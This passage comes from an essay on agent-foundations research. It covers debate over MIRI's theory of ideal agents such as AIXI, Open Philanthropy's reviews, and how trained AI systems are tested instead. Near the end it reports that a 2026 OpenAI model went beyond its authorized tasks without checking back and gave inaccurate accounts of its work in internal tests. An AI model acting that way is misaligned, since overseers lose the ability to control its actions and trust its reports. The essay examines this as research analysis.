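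Ngo excluded brute-force rules like AIXI as counterexamples, even though AIXI's formula fits on one line. He did so for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology. Every organism obeys the laws of physics, but a biologist who knows only those laws can't explain why a peacock has its tail.

A defender of the research compared it to early astronomy. People who believed that planets move in circles were wrong, but they were closer to success than anyone who thought the heavens too complicated for mathematics, because looking for a simple curve eventually led to the right one. This is a fair point about method, but planetary orbits turned out to be simple, and the dispute is about whether intelligence is simple too.

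Others objected that Ngo had misidentified the disagreement, since someone can doubt that rationality has a crisp theory and still think the research is worthwhile. By 2020, Ngo preferred to ask how much we can learn about the AI systems people will build by studying the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He has since written that he changed his position dramatically and now holds a view very close to the realism he had criticized.

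### The reviews and MIRI's record

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mainly publicized the risks of advanced AI. In 2013, it changed its name and made mathematical research its main work, under an agenda it called Agent Foundations. In 2015, its research team had three members. In May 2016, it added a second agenda, on safe systems descended from current machine learning.

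That year Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, examined five recent MIRI results on the first agenda. Four concerned beliefs about mathematical statements that take too much computation to prove, and one concerned systems that reason about themselves. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and eight academics assessed the work. They found most of it technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The strong consensus was that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

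The verdict on quality is weaker evidence than it looks. No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its earlier work but had not yet published. Soares had also predicted that most reviewers would be lukewarm. But this makes the research harder to judge too. So does Yudkowsky's expectation that any technique that ended up in a safe AI would have a core so simple that a reviewer would think it obvious. If he was right, a paper might not impress a reviewer either because it was a failure or because it had the kind of simple idea MIRI was looking for.

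In the disagreement about usefulness, one reviewer expected real AI systems to reason by heuristics and so avoid obstacles from mathematical logic. Soares answered that heuristics approximating something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either. This argument is persuasive for programs designed to approximate an ideal, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, which shares AIXI's problems with exploration. It is less persuasive for a network trained on human examples, which may not approximate any ideal that someone has written down.

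Another reviewer objected to guarantees that hold only in the limit. A system that satisfies them could be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning method's tendency to overestimate how good its options are. Soares agreed that such research is valuable but expected other people to do it anyway. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI gets built first.

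Daniel Dewey proposed the value-learning agent in 2011 and later led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. In 2017 he wrote that he agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason. But he had found no case in which a complete theory of this type had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that such theory would apply to early advanced AI, and about 20 percent that a mature version would significantly help to make AI safe if people did little other safety research.

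He halved this figure to 10 percent after taking other research into account. He favored training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of instead. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed, and it could learn rules of thumb and sanity checks that nobody has formalized. He still wanted some of MIRI's research to continue, because few others would do it and a 10 percent chance of it being very helpful was worth paying for.

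Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and tree search. He considered Bayes and Shannon better examples of useful theory. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to the C programming language's choice, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor but was still causing security holes decades later. The comparison shows that small foundational choices can matter, but not that a theory of ideal agents would reveal which ones.

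MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 its largest grant so far and planned to double its research team. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy work and public communication over technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year to continue independently.

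### Systems that come out of training

The most capable AI systems of 2026 also have a specification, but it covers the network's architecture (how its calculations are arranged), the data and the training objective, such as a low log loss on text or a high score from graders. Developers choose all three, which exist as code that runs. Training then sets the network's parameters, and nobody writes down the resulting system's beliefs or goals.

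| | AIXI | A trained language model acting for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The universal prior, updated by Bayes' rule | Whatever the trained parameters encode |
| Choice of action | The highest expected total reward | The outputs that training made likely |
| Goal | The sum of the rewards | Developers state intentions and reward examples of them |
| How people find out what it will do | By proof | By running it |

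OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the last row. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, where it was to handle long tasks with little supervision, but announced on September 28 that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

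According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. Dewey's value-learning formula would settle this trade-off exactly, but only with the missing rule that connects what people say with what they want. OpenAI's developers had to find the balance by adjusting the training and testing the result.

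The case supports both sides. Testing revealed the problem before the public got the model, and no theorem about AIXI would have revealed it. The model is also strong evidence that people can build very capable systems without a theory of ideal agents. Soares could answer that his distinction allows for this. Predicting text is a task with a score, and Solomonoff had solved such tasks in principle by 1964. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure concerns what a user has authorized, a problem nobody knows how to solve even with an unlimited computer. This fits the distinction well, but one case is weak support, and more or better training examples may fix the problem without any new theory.

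Even careful testing can miss failures that depend on conditions the testers did not consider. Soares gives the example of a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a program modelled on evolution searched for a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One solution had no capacitors, which any human designer would have used. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified the signal of a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test but would have failed in any room without that computer. A simulation that included only the features the experimenters thought relevant would have left out radio waves, so no number of simulated tests would have shown that this could happen.

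An owner who bought a trained model to water her greenhouse would be in a similar position. She could test it all summer with dry soil, leaking valves and misleading instructions, and learn a great deal about how it handles them. If a hose then burst for the first time, she could predict the model's response only from similar situations she had tested. AIXI's definition determines what AIXI would do in that case, but nobody can compute the action, and it might not be what she wanted.
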